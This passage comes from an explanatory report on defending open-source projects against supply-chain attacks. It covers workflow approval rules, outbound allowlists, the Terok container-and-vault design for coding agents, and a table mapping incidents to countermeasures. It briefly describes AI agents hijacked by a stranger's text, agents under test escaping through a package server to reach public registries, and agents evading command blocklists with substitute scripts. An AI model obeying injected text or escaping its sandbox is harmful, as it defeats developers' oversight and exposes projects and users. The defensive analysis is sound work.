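| July 28 | GitHub | Suspicious workflow runs in public repositories wait for approval | Approve the legitimate ones |
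| December 2 | GitHub | pull_request_target blocked by default in public repositories | Set a policy if it needs the trigger |

npm has also stopped running dependencies' installation scripts unless the user allows them, according to SecurityWeek. That would have interfered with the Nx malware, which ran on installation. AsyncAPI's attacker avoided the restriction by having the malware run when a program loaded the package.

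### Outbound connections and isolated agents

Even after malware starts running, it often has to download its main component, and it has to send the data it steals somewhere. Allowing a build machine to contact only a short list of addresses may block both steps. The code in AsyncAPI's malicious pull request was written to fetch a script from a text-sharing site, and the published packages fetched theirs from a public file-sharing network, neither of which a documentation build needs to contact.

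Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed addresses, and builds will fail whenever a dependency moves to an address that isn't on it. An attacker can also send data through an allowed address. The Nx malware posted stolen credentials on GitHub, which hardly any project could block, and OpenAI's agents got out through a package server.

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer built Terok, a free tool for running coding agents that combines such a list with three other barriers (*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, 2026). The agent works in a container, where it can run any command. A vault outside the container holds the access tokens and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service but can't read or leak the token. The agent also pushes its changes to a local copy of the repository, and the developer decides which ones go to the real one.

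They chose this over two simpler approaches. Asking the user to approve every command works until the user gets tired and allows everything. Lists of forbidden commands fail because agents find substitutes, such as a Python script that does the same thing as a banned git command.

These barriers would limit what a hijacked agent could do even if it fully obeyed the attacker. A volunteer would still have to review the changes, and Vyskočil and colleagues admit that malicious code an agent has deliberately hidden isn't easy to find. They also assume that the agent can't break out of the container, and they report no tests of how well the whole arrangement resists attack.

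Isolating the agent in a container is also not enough if its user interface runs outside the container. The tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, for example, ran in the developer's editor. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, therefore recommends restricting the editor as well as the commands an agent runs.

### Which measures fit which cases

Nobody has rerun these attacks with the missing measures in place, so the matches in the table are judgements from the published accounts.

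| Kind of case | Measures that would have stopped or limited it | Detectors that could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside code in a workflow with project rights (hackerbot-claw, AsyncAPI, TanStack) | No project rights for outside code; narrow tokens; approval of releases | AI review, if the workflow waits for the verdict; package scanners for malicious releases |
| Triage agent misled by a stranger's text (Cline) | No shell access or shared cache for the agent; approval of releases | A monitor on the agent; package scanners |
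| Release through a hijacked account (Axios, agent-framework) | Exact versions and a waiting period for users; approval of releases, unless the attacker can give it | Package scanners |
| Malware that starts the developer's own agent (Nx, the Trivy extension) | A waiting period; restricted outbound access; tokens kept out of the agent's reach | Package and extension scanners |
| Setup guide that leads to the wrong package | An isolated environment; access to approved registries only | A monitor that checks where packages come from |
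| Bug report that requests a harmful change (the Django test) | Review by a maintainer who knows why the code is there | AI review, though Copilot missed it |
| Malicious pull request from an agent under test (myNetwork) | For the operator, no open internet access; for the project, held workflow runs and careful review | A monitor on the agent; AI review |
| Agents under test that reach registries and platforms (RubyGems, PyPI, Hugging Face) | An isolated environment with no route to public services, including through a package server | A monitor on the agents; package scanners; the victim's own monitoring |
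| Commits pushed with stolen tokens (the November campaign) | Short-lived tokens; required review of workflow files | Scanners that check changes as they arrive |
| Patient fake contributor who becomes a maintainer (XZ) | A second reviewer, with luck | None reliably; a developer noticed slow logins |
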